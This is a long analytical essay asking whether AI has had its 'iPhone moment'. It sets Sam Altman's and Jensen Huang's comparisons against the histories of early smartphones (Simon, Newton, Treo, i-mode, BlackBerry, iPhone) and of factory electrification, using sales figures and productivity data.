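# Early smartphones and the AI boom: what failed precursors show about timing and adoption

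## The comparison between AI and the first smartphones

Inventions often work for years before many people use them. Phones that could send email and run small programs were on sale well before Apple released the iPhone in 2007, but most people didn't own one. The usual explanation is that they lacked something essential, such as a good touchscreen or a fast mobile network. People who build, sell and study artificial intelligence (AI) now use this history to argue about how far along AI is and how soon it will change ordinary work.

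Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made the comparison in an interview that the podcaster David Senra released on 23 August 2026. Altman had owned a Palm Treo, an early smartphone, around 2003. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he said that most of what the iPhone needed already existed by then, but the product idea was missing. He thinks AI today also has "all of the technological pieces", but that nobody has yet made the product that changes how people use computers. He called this "mostly a product failure".

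Altman also admitted that he had misjudged how soon AI would disrupt businesses. Senra asked him about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, that 2026 would be the year every business was up for grabs. Altman thought this was true of many software businesses but doubted it was true of others. When OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest model, in 2023, he had expected disruption to follow quickly, but it did not. People kept buying from the same companies, just as they had kept driving to Blockbuster's video shops after Netflix began posting DVDs. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines", he said. He gave his own habits as another example. OpenAI makes Codex, an agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer), yet he still scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open.

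The interview therefore contains two explanations for slow change. If the cause is poor product design, one good design could set off rapid change at almost any time, but if the cause is habit, even a good design will spread slowly. Altman gives both explanations in 虎嗅's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation. He says that he does not know what would make him use his own tools more fully, that ingrained routines may only change gradually, and that better products would make the change easier.

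His claim that the pieces all exist is also somewhat too strong. In the same translation, he concedes that the Treo lacked multi-touch, which lets a screen follow several fingers at once, though he thought the product ideas mattered more. Apple's experience partly supports him. The Computer History Museum's *Computing for the Whole World*, an account of a conversation with the iPhone engineer Tony Fadell, reports that Steve Jobs insisted on using a finger instead of a stylus before Apple had acquired multi-touch. But the hardware team then needed about five months to be sure multi-touch would succeed, starting from a version the size of a ping-pong table. The idea came first, but it depended on technology that the phones of 2003 did not have.

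Altman named other shortages too. He felt "more limited at this point" by how much useful context the AI has about him, according to The AI Corner, a newsletter that quotes the interview at length. Clever design alone cannot supply that context, since somebody has to give the software access to the mail, the chat threads and the customer complaints. A month earlier, on the YouTube channel Relentless, he had named chips and electricity as the main physical limits on abundant machine intelligence, as 茄子 reported in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026). These statements are compatible, because context limits how well an assistant serves one person, while chips and power limit how many people it can serve. But they mean that "all of the pieces" covers less than it seems to.

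In August, Altman took back a belief about how fast the economy responds, but he has not become cautious about the technology itself. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he told a conference on 1 December that progress had sped up during the year, that he expected it to speed up again, and that people's expectations of AI will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027.

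### Two readings that differ from Altman's

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said AI had reached its iPhone moment more than three years before Altman said it had not. ETCentric's *Nvidia Chief Suggests ChatGPT Marks an AI Inflection Point* (2023) covers a talk at Berkeley's business school in which Huang said ChatGPT had opened millions of people's eyes to AI, as the iPhone had to mobile computing. In March 2023 he told Nvidia's annual conference, "We are at the iPhone moment of AI". In a longer passage printed by BigDATAwire (2023), he also said that a new computing platform had been invented.

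ChatGPT's widespread use supports Huang's reading. It had a million users five days after its release in November 2022. NVIDIA's *GTC Keynote Wrap-Up* put the number above 100 million by the time of the March speech, and The AI Corner puts it at 900 million a week for August 2026, though the newsletter gives no source. The first two figures count total users and the last counts weekly users, but even a weekly figure well below 900 million would mean mass use, which would be hard to reconcile with a comparison to the Treo. On this reading, the breakthrough has already happened, and people and firms are now in the slower process of working out what to do with it.

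User counts are limited as evidence here because they count a person who asks one question a week the same as a person who has reorganised a whole job around the tool. Altman was talking about the second kind of change. Huang has also reused his label. In March 2026, according to *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026), he called OpenClaw, a free agent program by an Austrian developer, "definitely the next ChatGPT". The Decoder reports that he also called it "the iPhone of tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that models process) and the fastest-growing application in history, a title that Nvidia had given to ChatGPT in 2023. He promised a "ChatGPT moment" for robots too, which was around the corner in early 2025 and "nearly here" a year later, as Goldman noted in *A year ago, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang said the ‘ChatGPT moment’ for robotics*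 (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that all of these run on, so Huang has a reason to see turning points. A more charitable interpretation is that chatbots, agents and robots are separate products, and each has its own turning point.

Other researchers hold that important technical pieces do not exist yet. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's models. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, quoted him calling large language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting the next fragment of a text. LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system that uses an internal model of the world to predict the results of possible actions and so to plan. If he is right, improving chatbots is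 like improving the keyboard on a Treo. LeCun has a stake in the question because he founded a company to pursue the alternative.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is less dismissive of the current approach. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *AGI is still a decade away*, he estimated that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can, was about ten years off. He said agents could not yet retain what users taught them or operate a computer well enough. He thought these problems were hard but solvable, and guessed that solving them would take a decade. Part of this assessment is now out of date. By August 2026, Altman was describing Codex as a new way to operate a computer and saying he ought to use it more.

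LeCun and Karpathy are talking about human-level intelligence, Altman about how people work with computers, and Huang about how many people have adopted the technology. A product can spread widely without matching a human mind, so LeCun could be right about language models and Huang right about ChatGPT. Altman declined to call the newest models smart enough, only "quite smart", in 虎嗅's translation. The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest and concerns which product is the equivalent of the iPhone, and whether technical obstacles still separate that product from the change in working life that they all expect at some point.

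### The terms

Arguments of this kind easily go wrong when one word has two meanings, especially when "the technology" means the device in one sentence and everything around the device in the next. The table lists terms that distinguish the two.

| Term | Meaning | Smartphone example |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | A working product with the core function of a later success that did not itself reach mass use | The Palm Treo |
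| Component | A part inside the product | The multi-touch screen |
| Complement | Something outside the product that it needs to be useful | A mobile network fast enough for web pages |
| Building block | Any component or complement without which the product does not spread | The screen and the network both qualify if buyers will not do without either |
| Bottleneck | The building block that currently limits the whole | The network, when the screen is good and pages take a minute to load |
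| Takeoff | The point at which sales or use turn from slow to rapid growth | The year in which smartphone sales stop creeping up and start to multiply |
| Diffusion | The spread of a technology through a population after its first use | Smartphones passing from business travellers to schoolchildren |
| S-curve | The slow, then fast, then slow path that performance or adoption often follows | Ownership levelling off once nearly everyone who wants a smartphone has one |
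| General-purpose technology | A technology used across most sectors that keeps improving and prompts further inventions in them | Smartphones serving banks, shops and taxi firms, and making app-based ride-hailing possible |

Writers on AI safety often use "takeoff" for a runaway process in which AI improves itself, but here it refers only to sales and use. An S-curve of performance also differs from an S-curve of adoption, because a model can improve quickly while the number of people who rely on it hardly changes. Altman says roughly this happened to software after GPT-4.

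The product idea in Altman's diagnosis is not a building block under these definitions, because it is neither a part inside the device nor a thing outside it. The missing context is a building block if assistants cannot spread without it. In that case it is a complement, made up of other people's records and the permission to read them.

### Three claims inside the analogy

The comparison with smartphones packs together three claims, and evidence could support one of them while sinking another.

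1. Precursors failed because a building block was missing.
2. An observer who watches the building blocks can foresee the date of success.
3. The same method can identify the stage that AI has reached now.

The claim about failure is hard to test because failed products tend to have several faults at once. According to an account of Palm's early years published by Red Hat, the handheld computers of the 1990s, including Apple's Newton, were too big and too heavy, and their software was too slow. Any of these faults might have been decisive, or all of them together. In hindsight, one can always find something a failed product lacked, so if "the right idea" counts as a building block, no case could ever count against the claim. Excluding ideas makes the claim testable. Altman's view then counts partly against it, since he holds that the Treo had most of the parts it needed and fell short because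 it lacked an idea. A precursor that had every building block and still failed, perhaps because of bad pricing or bad luck, would be clear evidence against the claim.

Predicting when a technology will succeed is much harder than explaining afterwards why it failed. The observer has to know in advance which components matter, how fast each is improving, and what level will be good enough. An analyst with a Treo in 2003 could have carefully projected progress in batteries and processors and left out multi-touch. Altman made a different mistake. In 2023 he already had the component and knew more about it than almost anyone, but he misjudged how quickly customers would respond. Altman also told Senra that Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, two founders of computer science, discussed thinking machines over coffee in the 1940s and expected them in about fifteen years. This retold anecdote is weak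 evidence, but it shows how a forecast can correctly predict a technology and still be decades off on the date.

The people quoted above are about as well informed as anyone, yet they variously place AI before the iPhone, after it, or at a point where the necessary parts are still missing. They disagree partly because they are talking about different products, so the question has to be asked separately for chatbots, agents and human-level systems, and "AI" as a whole may not have a stage. The choice of comparison may also contribute. In October 2026, the host of *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), an episode of Cheeky Pint, asked Altman what reminded him of the early internet, and he readily described children making whole video games in ten minutes. An analogy that fits whenever someone suggests it is weak evidence about timing. The comparison could show that AI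 is nearing takeoff only if there were a sign that observers could recognize beforehand and that was absent in products that never took off.

No single kind of evidence can settle all three claims. Histories of particular inventions can show in detail how a missing part held a product back, but they mostly cover inventions that later succeeded and leave out similar ones that never did. Mathematical models can show what follows if a product needs all its building blocks at once, such as whether progress on one of them would be visible in sales, but they can't show that real products behave that way. Statistics on many products give the typical wait between launch and takeoff and, more usefully for a forecaster, how widely the waits vary. The best way to find out which fault was decisive is to rebuild an old system with one building block changed. This works unusually well for AI because researchers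 can run an old training algorithm on a modern chip, although they can't recreate the customers of 1995. Surveys and workplace studies measure how much people use AI now and how it affects their output, which bears directly on the dispute between Huang and Altman. The most direct test of foresight is to compare dated forecasts made before the event with what happened.

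## The smartphone from 1994 to 2008

IBM demonstrated a prototype telephone with a built-in computer at the Comdex trade show in Las Vegas in November 1992. It could make calls, send faxes and email, keep a calendar, and show maps, share prices and news. The commercial version, the Simon Personal Communicator, went on sale in August 1994 for $899 with a two-year contract through BellSouth Cellular, a mobile operator covering fifteen American states. BellSouth sold about 50,000 in six months and stopped selling it in February 1995. IBM had begun work on a smaller successor but abandoned it.

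The Simon had obvious faults. It weighed 510 grams, its battery lasted about an hour, and it sent data by dialling over an analogue voice network at 2,400 bits per second. At that speed, a page of plain text took around eight seconds, and a 100-kilobyte web page would have taken more than five minutes. Owners could add programs through a card slot, but only one outside company ever wrote one, called DispatchIt. It cost $2,999 for the office computer and $299 for each phone. BellSouth announced DispatchIt in March 1995, a month after it had stopped selling the Simon.

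Apple's Newton MessagePad, a handheld computer with no telephone, came out a year before the Simon. Its main attraction was handwriting recognition, which worked so badly that newspapers joked about it. By most accounts Apple sold about 50,000 in the first three months, roughly twice the Simon's pace, but demand faded and Steve Jobs ended the project in 1998. Later models recognized handwriting much better but still did not sell widely, so poor recognition was probably not the only reason for the Newton's weak sales.

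General Magic, which Apple had spun off in 1990, tried something more ambitious. Its engineers, including Tony Fadell, wrote software for handheld communicators that Sony and Motorola built. An owner who wanted a cheap flight would describe it, and the device would send a small program called an agent to search the airline's computer and return with the answer. This suited slow connections because the agent crossed the network only once in each direction, however many flights it checked. But it worked only if the airline's computer ran General Magic's own language, Telescript, and hardly any company's did. AT&T operated the one large Telescript network and closed it in 1996, by which time businesses were putting up web pages that anybody with a browser could read. People who worked at General Magic recall selling only a few thousand of Sony's devices. The agents needed compatible computers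 at other companies, which General Magic could not supply alone. Today's AI agents have an easier start because they can use websites and files made for people.

Nokia, the Finnish company that dominated mobile phones for most of this period, released its 9000 Communicator in 1996. The phone opened lengthwise to reveal a keyboard and a wide screen, and it could handle fax, email and simple web pages. It weighed 397 grams, cost about £1,000 in Britain and received data at 9,600 bits per second. Nokia kept making Communicators for a decade, so some business customers wanted them, but they never became common.

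### Products that suited the parts available

The devices that sold well in these years needed less from their components. Palm's Pilot, a pocket organiser from 1996, cost $299 and had no radio. It did little more than hold a diary and an address book copied from the owner's PC. Apple had tried to make the Newton read everybody's handwriting. Palm instead made recognition easy by asking people to learn a simplified alphabet in which most letters were a single stroke. It sold about a million Pilots in eighteen months.

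The Canadian firm Research In Motion (RIM) did something similar with email. Its BlackBerry, on sale from 1999, used slow paging networks, which were good enough for short text messages. A server in the customer's office monitored each employee's mailbox and forwarded new messages at once, so nobody had to dial in to check. A small keyboard let people reply with their thumbs. RIM shipped about 605,000 handhelds in 2003 and 2.18 million in 2004, according to the market-research firm Gartner (2005). Because the full service depended on an office server, most early customers were companies. RIM began marketing seriously to consumers in 2006 with a smaller model called the Pearl.

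Neither attracted nearly as many users as i-mode, which NTT DoCoMo, Japan's largest mobile operator, launched in February 1999. The first i-mode phones had small screens and number keys, and they received data at 9,600 bits per second, the same speed as Nokia's Communicator. Yet i-mode had a million subscribers within six months, ten million within eighteen months and thirty million before the end of 2001.

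DoCoMo managed this mainly by supplying complements. The phones were always connected, and DoCoMo charged by the amount of data instead of by the minute, so a short page cost very little. Publishers wrote pages in a cut-down version of HTML, the web's standard language, so a company with a website could make an i-mode version cheaply. DoCoMo collected the fees for approved sites through the phone bill and kept 9 percent, which allowed even small publishers to charge for a horoscope or a ringtone. It also told manufacturers what kind of handsets to build. European operators licensed i-mode from 2002 and attracted far fewer customers. They had less control over handsets, but their customers were also more likely to have a PC at home and less likely to spend hours on commuter trains, and these causes are hard to separate.

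Most smartphones outside Japan, and many inside it, ran Symbian, an operating system that Nokia and several other phone makers owned jointly. Manufacturers shipped 6.67 million Symbian phones in 2003 and 14.38 million in 2004, the third year in a row that shipments had more than doubled, according to All About Symbian's *Symbian Announce Q4 2004 Figures* (2005). The phones already had 4,001 independent programs, but finding a compatible one was difficult because developers sold them through scattered websites and a program for one model might not run on another. Many owners bought a Symbian phone for its good camera and probably never installed anything.

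The Treo, Altman's example, sold in small numbers by comparison. It came from Handspring, which two of Palm's founders had started. Invention & Technology's *Killer Apps* (2009) notes that by 2002 Treo 180 owners could download and install small programs. Palm then bought Handspring and, by Gartner's estimate, shipped about 1.1 million Treos in 2004. The Register's *Smart phone shipments break records* (2005) reported that Palm's smartphone shipments had grown 154 percent in a year and that Palm led the American market, but that its newest model, the Treo 650, was not yet on sale elsewhere. Nokia shipped almost five million smartphones in the last quarter of 2004 alone.

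### How the parts changed between the Simon and the iPhone

Apple released the iPhone in the United States on 29 June 2007, almost thirteen years after the Simon.

| | Simon (1994) | First iPhone (2007) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price with two-year contract | $899, later $599 | $599 with 8 GB, $399 from September | One third lower at launch |
| Weight | 510 g | 135 g | 3.8 times lighter |
| Processor | 16 MHz, 16-bit | 412 MHz, 32-bit | 26 times the clock speed |
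| Working memory | 1 MB | 128 MB | 128 times |
| Storage | 1 MB | 8 GB | About 8,000 times |
| Screen | 160 × 293 pixels, monochrome | 320 × 480 pixels, colour | 3.3 times the pixels |
| Input | Stylus, one point at a time | Several fingers at once | No meaningful ratio |
| Battery | Nickel-cadmium, about 1 hour | Lithium-ion, up to 8 hours of calls by Apple's figure | Up to 8 times |
| Mobile data | 2,400 bits per second | About 237,000 bits per second at best, plus Wi-Fi | About 100 times, without Wi-Fi |
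| Software from other firms | One program | Web pages only, until July 2008 | None |

American consumer prices rose by about 40 percent between the two launches, so in real terms the iPhone cost less than half as much as the Simon. But price alone cannot explain the Simon's failure. BellSouth eventually cut the Simon's price to $599, a third below its launch price in real terms, and it still remained a minor product.

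Memory, storage and processing power improved mainly because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on a chip. Memory doubled seven times in thirteen years, or about once every 22 months. This is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Storage doubled thirteen times in the same period. It improved faster because engineers learned to keep more than one bit in each flash memory cell, and because digital cameras and music players created a huge market for flash. Processing power grew by more than the ratio of clock speeds, since the iPhone's chip also did more work in each clock cycle.

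Battery life improved for several reasons. Lithium-ion cells, which Sony first sold commercially in 1991, before the Simon came out, store a few times as much energy per gram as nickel-cadmium ones. Smaller chips also used less power. The digital network that the iPhone used reduced power use further, because a phone transmitted for only about an eighth of the time during a call, rather than continuously as on the Simon's analogue network.

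Multi-touch came from outside the phone business, from work that phone companies had little reason to follow. The Simon's screen had two layers that a stylus pressed together, and its software could register only one point. A multi-touch surface instead has a grid of electrodes that measures the small electrical change each finger causes. Wayne Westerman and John Elias developed a way of doing this at the University of Delaware, partly because typing hurt Westerman's hands. They founded FingerWorks to sell keyboards and touchpads that needed only a light touch, and Apple bought the company in 2005.

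Pricing and software explain much of the rest. AT&T, the only American operator to offer the iPhone, sold it with unlimited data, so owners did not have to worry about the cost of each page. Apple's browser, Safari, grew out of an engine that volunteers had written for desktop computers running Linux, a free operating system. Safari depended on better chips too, because displaying full web pages took a fast processor and plenty of memory, but better chips alone would not have produced a browser or led an operator to stop charging by the megabyte.

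The economist Mariana Mazzucato traced the origins of many of these parts in her book *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She lists twelve technologies behind the iPod, iPhone and iPad, and argues that governments helped to pay for all of them at an early stage:

- microprocessors
- memory chips
- small hard drives
- liquid-crystal displays
- lithium batteries
- digital signal processing
- the internet
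- the web's basic standards, HTTP and HTML
- mobile networks
- satellite positioning (GPS)
- the click wheel and the multi-touch screen
- the voice assistant Siri

She argues that governments took risks that private investors would not. She doesn't claim that governments designed the iPhone, and she credits Apple with combining the parts well.

Alberto Mingardi replied in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015) that public funding at some point in a technology's past does not show that the state foresaw or guided the result. The American military, for example, did not develop satellite positioning to help people find restaurants. The list also fits the first iPhone only loosely, since the phone had no hard drive, click wheel, satellite positioning or Siri. Private companies did much of the work on some of the technologies listed, including lithium batteries, to which Exxon,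 Asahi Kasei and Sony made important contributions. Nearly everything on the list was available to Nokia as well as Apple, so it can't explain why Apple, rather than Nokia, made the iPhone.

Mazzucato's history and Mingardi's objection support the same conclusion about timing. If soldiers, chemists, volunteers and a man with sore hands developed the smartphone's parts for their own reasons, nobody was arranging for those parts to be ready together. Only the chips improved on a schedule that an outsider could have projected in 1994.

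### Smartphone sales before and after 2007

If the iPhone supplied something essential that earlier smartphones lacked, smartphone sales might be expected to jump after it appeared. This is hard to check because research firms counted different things. Canalys' *64 million smart phones shipped worldwide in 2006* (2007) gives separate figures for smartphones and for wireless handhelds, meaning pocket computers with a data connection, but the Canalys figures for the next year, in Palm Infocenter's *Smartphones Showed Strong Growth in 2007*, combine the two. Gartner (2009) counted sales to customers, while Canalys counted shipments from manufacturers. The table therefore compares each year only with a figure from the same source.

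| Year | Millions of devices | Growth on the year before | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14.4 | 116% | Symbian phones only (All About Symbian) |
| 2005 | 39.4 | Not comparable | Smartphones shipped (Canalys) |
| 2006 | 64.1 | 63% | Smartphones shipped (Canalys) |
| 2007 | 115 | 60% | Smartphones and wireless handhelds shipped (Palm Infocenter) |
| 2007 | 122.3 | Not comparable | Smartphones sold to customers (Gartner) |
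| 2008 | 139.3 | 13.9% | Smartphones sold to customers (Gartner) |

The worldwide smartphone market grew about as fast in 2007 as in 2006. Apple sold 3.3 million iPhones in 2007, or 2.7 percent of Gartner's total, which was too few to make much difference. Comparing the Canalys figure for 2006 with the Gartner figure for 2007 gives a misleading growth rate of 91 percent, which readers could easily credit to the iPhone.

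Other estimates vary but also show that the market was already large. For 2006, ABI Research counted 70.9 million smartphones, according to Microwaves & RF, and IDC counted 80.5 million under a broader definition. IDC attributed the growth to a wider choice of models and to prices that had fallen below $200, according to Palm Infocenter's *Converged Mobile Device Market Grows 42% in 2006*. But most people were still buying simpler phones. Gartner figures in techpartner.news put worldwide sales of all mobile phones at 990.9 million that year, so smartphones made up about 6.5 percent of sales if the Canalys count is used.

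Growth slowed sharply in 2008, which Gartner blamed on a lack of attractive new models late in the year and an economic downturn that left many people unable to afford data plans. Nokia estimated much faster growth of 37 percent, from 117 million to 161 million, according to Directions on Microsoft (2009). On either estimate, worldwide sales grew more slowly in the first full year of iPhone sales than in the year before the iPhone existed. Counts compiled later show about 174 million sales in 2009, 298 million in 2010 and 486 million in 2011. The fastest growth since the iPhone's launch was therefore in 2010, three years after it, when many manufacturers were selling phones that ran Google's Android system, often at lower prices.

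Growth was much faster in North America. Palm Infocenter's report of the Canalys figures shows shipments there doubling from 10.3 million in 2006 to 20.9 million in 2007. In the last quarter of 2007 they were 222 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with increases of 79 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 23 percent in Asia and the Pacific. Gartner reported that the North American market grew another 69 percent in 2008, compared with 14 percent worldwide.

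The iPhone probably contributed to this growth, but it cannot account for most of it in 2007. Even if every iPhone sold that year had stayed in North America, iPhones would have made up only about a third of the region's extra 10.6 million devices. RIM more than doubled its worldwide shipments in 2007 and had 41 percent of the American market in the last quarter, while Apple had 28 percent. The iPhone may have helped RIM by making Americans more curious about smartphones, but RIM had been growing quickly for years.

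Smartphones had taken off worldwide by about 2004, three years before the iPhone. The familiar story that they were a curiosity until Apple arrived is much truer of the United States than of Japan or Europe. North America accounted for only about 14 percent of the world's smartphones and wireless handhelds in 2006.

### The web and the App Store

The iPhone soon stood out for how people used it, which sales figures don't measure. *How the iPhone is Changing the Wireless Industry* (2008) quotes a December 2007 survey by Net Applications, which found that iPhones accounted for 0.09 percent of page views on the web. That was 50 percent more than all devices running Windows CE, the system underneath Microsoft's phones, although Microsoft's partners had been selling such devices for a decade. Apple had sold about four million iPhones by January, while more than 20 million Windows phones were in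 circulation. The average iPhone must therefore have loaded at least seven times as many pages as the average Windows phone.

West and Mace, in *Browsing as the killer app*, attribute the iPhone's success to its approach to the web. A killer app is a use so attractive that people buy a device for it. Since the mid-1990s, the phone industry had hoped to build a separate mobile internet with its own sites and its own network of suppliers. Apple treated the phone as another way to reach the internet people already used on their computers, and it drew on its skills as a computer maker in combining hardware and software. Apple could therefore use millions of existing pages, while operators planning a separate mobile internet had to persuade publishers to write new ones, as DoCoMo had done.

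This explanation fits the survey well, but the survey cannot separate the effect of the browser from that of the data plan. The Computerworld writer Seth Weintraub credited both. A Windows phone owner who paid by the megabyte had good reason to avoid the web even with a good browser. The iPhone also had Wi-Fi, and the people who queued for one in 2007 were presumably keener than average to use it. West and Mace's argument about widespread data use concerns the United States, and in Japan the separate mobile internet had succeeded years before. Still, other observers noticed the change at the time. *Forrester: iPhone will kill the old mobile Web* (Fortt, 2007) reported that Forrester, another research firm, told its clients within weeks of the launch that stripped-down mobile sites were becoming obsolete.

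At first, only Apple could write software for the iPhone, so ABI Research decided after the phone's announcement that it was not a smartphone but "a very high-end feature phone". Symbian phones had 8,736 independent programs by the end of 2007, according to Digital-Lifestyles' *Symbian Shift 77.3m Units In 2007*. Despite this head start, Symbian sales fell from 77.7 million in 2007 to 72.9 million in 2008, while iPhone sales more than tripled, according to Gartner's figures in Palm Infocenter's *Worldwide Smartphone Sales Grew 3.7% Last Quarter* (2009).

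Apple opened the App Store in July 2008. It put one store on every iPhone, checked each program before listing it, handled payment and kept 30 percent of the price. Bresnahan, Davis and Yin, in *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications*, attribute much of the rapid growth in apps to Apple and Google making them cheaper to develop and distribute. DoCoMo had solved much the same problem nine years earlier by billing users for other companies' pages. By January 2009 people had downloaded 500 million apps, roughly 34 for every iPhone sold by the end of 2008. The true average per device was lower because the iPod Touch could use the store too.

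Grigsby (2009) wrote in *iPhone App Store* that the store's success looked inevitable in hindsight but was far from obvious at the start of 2008. Apple had at first told developers to write web pages instead of native apps. The first iPhone therefore lacked third-party native apps, which people now regard as essential to a smartphone, and Apple had not initially planned to add them.

### Missing parts or a missing idea

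Altman's explanation, that the Treo had the parts but lacked the product idea, fits this evidence reasonably well for the years just before 2007. Several rival phones had better parts than the iPhone in important respects. Of the 68 Symbian models released in 2007, 46 could use 3G, the faster type of mobile network, and 20 had satellite positioning, while the first iPhone had neither. The networks existed too. Jamison reports in *Effects of Platform Components* that there were 268 million mobile broadband subscriptions worldwide in 2007. LG's Prada phone had a large touchscreen that worked with a finger, and Nokia was already using a browser built on the same engine as Safari. None of these phones changed the industry as the iPhone did.

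Palm's own products also support him. In October 2003 it released the Tungsten T3, a handheld with a 400 MHz processor and a 320 × 480 pixel screen, almost the iPhone's clock speed and exactly its number of pixels. The Treo 600, a phone from the same autumn, had a 144 MHz processor and a 160 × 160 screen, with fewer pixels than the Simon's. Parts close to the iPhone's were therefore on sale in a pocket-sized device four years earlier, but not in a phone.

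Other essential parts were not ready. FingerWorks had multi-touch in 2003, but on opaque pads, and Fadell's team later spent months finding out whether it could work in a phone. Several gigabytes of flash memory would have cost too much, and Apple began using flash in its music players only in 2005. American operators were used to deciding what a phone could do, so Apple had to persuade Cingular, which became AT&T, to let it develop the hardware and software by itself. Apple's phone depended on this permission as well as on its parts, and it is not clear that Palm could have obtained it in 2003.

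The industry was also closer to the right idea than "product failure" suggests. ABI Research had already written, in its report on 2006 sales, that physical design and the look and feel of the interface set smartphones apart. People knew that good design mattered, but it was hard to achieve with parts that were only just good enough. Apple started serious work on the iPhone in 2005, the year it bought FingerWorks, and released it in 2007. If the last component became available around 2005, the lack of the right idea explains little or none of the delay after that, since any company would have needed about two years to build the phone. Even with Altman's date of 2003, it explains only four of the thirteen years between the Simon and the iPhone. For most of the 1990s the parts were missing, and no design could have put a full web browser on a phone with one megabyte of memory.

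Sales of the second iPhone show that the first had left a lot of demand unmet, but not which of Apple's changes mattered most. The iPhone 3G went on sale in July 2008, keeping the basic design and adding some of the missing building blocks. *iPhone passes RIM, gains on Nokia* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008) reported that Apple shipped nearly 6.9 million iPhones in the third quarter, although about two million of them were still in stock at the end of it, according to Gartner. Apple had sold about 6.1 million of the original model in a little over a year. 3G arrived together with the App Store, satellite positioning, a launch in many more countries and an American price of $199 with a contract.

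The successes of i-mode, BlackBerry and Palm's Pilot also make it hard to treat parts and ideas as rival explanations. A slow network seriously limited anyone who wanted to show full web pages on a phone, but not RIM, which wanted to deliver short emails. Poor handwriting recognition hurt the Newton, and Palm avoided the problem by changing the alphabet users wrote in. The product idea determines which parts are needed and how good they have to be, so a claim that the parts were missing applies only to a particular product.

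This makes forecasting harder than the smooth improvement in chips would suggest. Someone who took the Simon's one megabyte of memory in 1994 and doubled it every two years would have predicted 128 megabytes in 2008, a year after the iPhone came out with that amount. But they would have had no reason to choose 128 megabytes as the target, because that depended on wanting a phone to show desktop web pages, which very few people had seen in August 1994.

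## Other technologies that came early: five case histories

Missing parts explain much of the smartphone's slow start, but nobody can test that explanation by selling the 1994 Simon again on a better network. Other inventions that arrived early allow sharper tests of particular explanations. Factory owners had good electric motors for decades before they gained much from them. Electric cars sold respectably in 1900 and then almost disappeared for a century. AT&T's Picturephone worked, but hardly anybody wanted one. Makers of virtual-reality headsets now have most of the better parts they were waiting for, so we can check whether buyers followed. A museum eventually built Charles Babbage's calculating engine, a famous Victorian failure, to see whether it would have worked.

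### Electric motors and the layout of factories

In an American factory of the 1880s, a steam engine or water wheel turned a steel shaft that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts from the shaft drove the machines below. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The shaft and belts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

Electric motors replaced this system in stages. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces them through engineers' reports from the time. Motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883, and for years owners put one where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. In the 1890s some new factories adopted group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one department. The last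 stage was unit drive, with a motor on every machine. A few manufacturers tried this before 1900, but it became the usual method only after the First World War.

Unit drive let managers arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes where the shafts had been. The U.S. Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories often got 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Fuel savings mattered much less, because energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. An owner who just swapped the engine for a motor therefore missed most of the benefit.

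Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* gives the horsepower of factory motors in census years. The table shows these figures beside Devine's figures for output per hour and for electricity's share of the power that drove machinery.

| Year | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | Electric share of factory drive | Share of motor power running on purchased electricity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
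|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 475 | Under 5% | 37% | 146 |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 25% | 36% | 167 |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 53% | 57% | 187 |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 78% | 64% | 322 |

Electricity's share grew fastest between 1909 and 1919, yet output per hour rose only 12 percent in that decade, compared with 72 percent in the next. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He used the delay to argue that economists should not be surprised if computers took decades to raise productivity.

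According to David, the missing building block was a redesigned factory. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that owners put off the redesign because it did not pay to tear down a plant that still worked. Many firms waited until the investment boom of the 1920s, when they built new single-storey plants around unit drive. The machines also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

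But employers in the 1920s also had a strong reason to use labour better, with or without electricity. War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices. David and Wright think electrification and this change in the labour market reinforced each other. National totals can't show how much each contributed, since both happened at once.

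In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) collected reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and compared mills that had electrified with those that had not yet done so, allowing for each mill's usual productivity. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent. The mills also added machinery, but this explained little of the gain, so Damron credits better layout, although he did not observe the layouts. Fully electric mills also outperformed those that kept some steam or water power, as David's account predicts, but better managers may have been more likely to choose full electrification.

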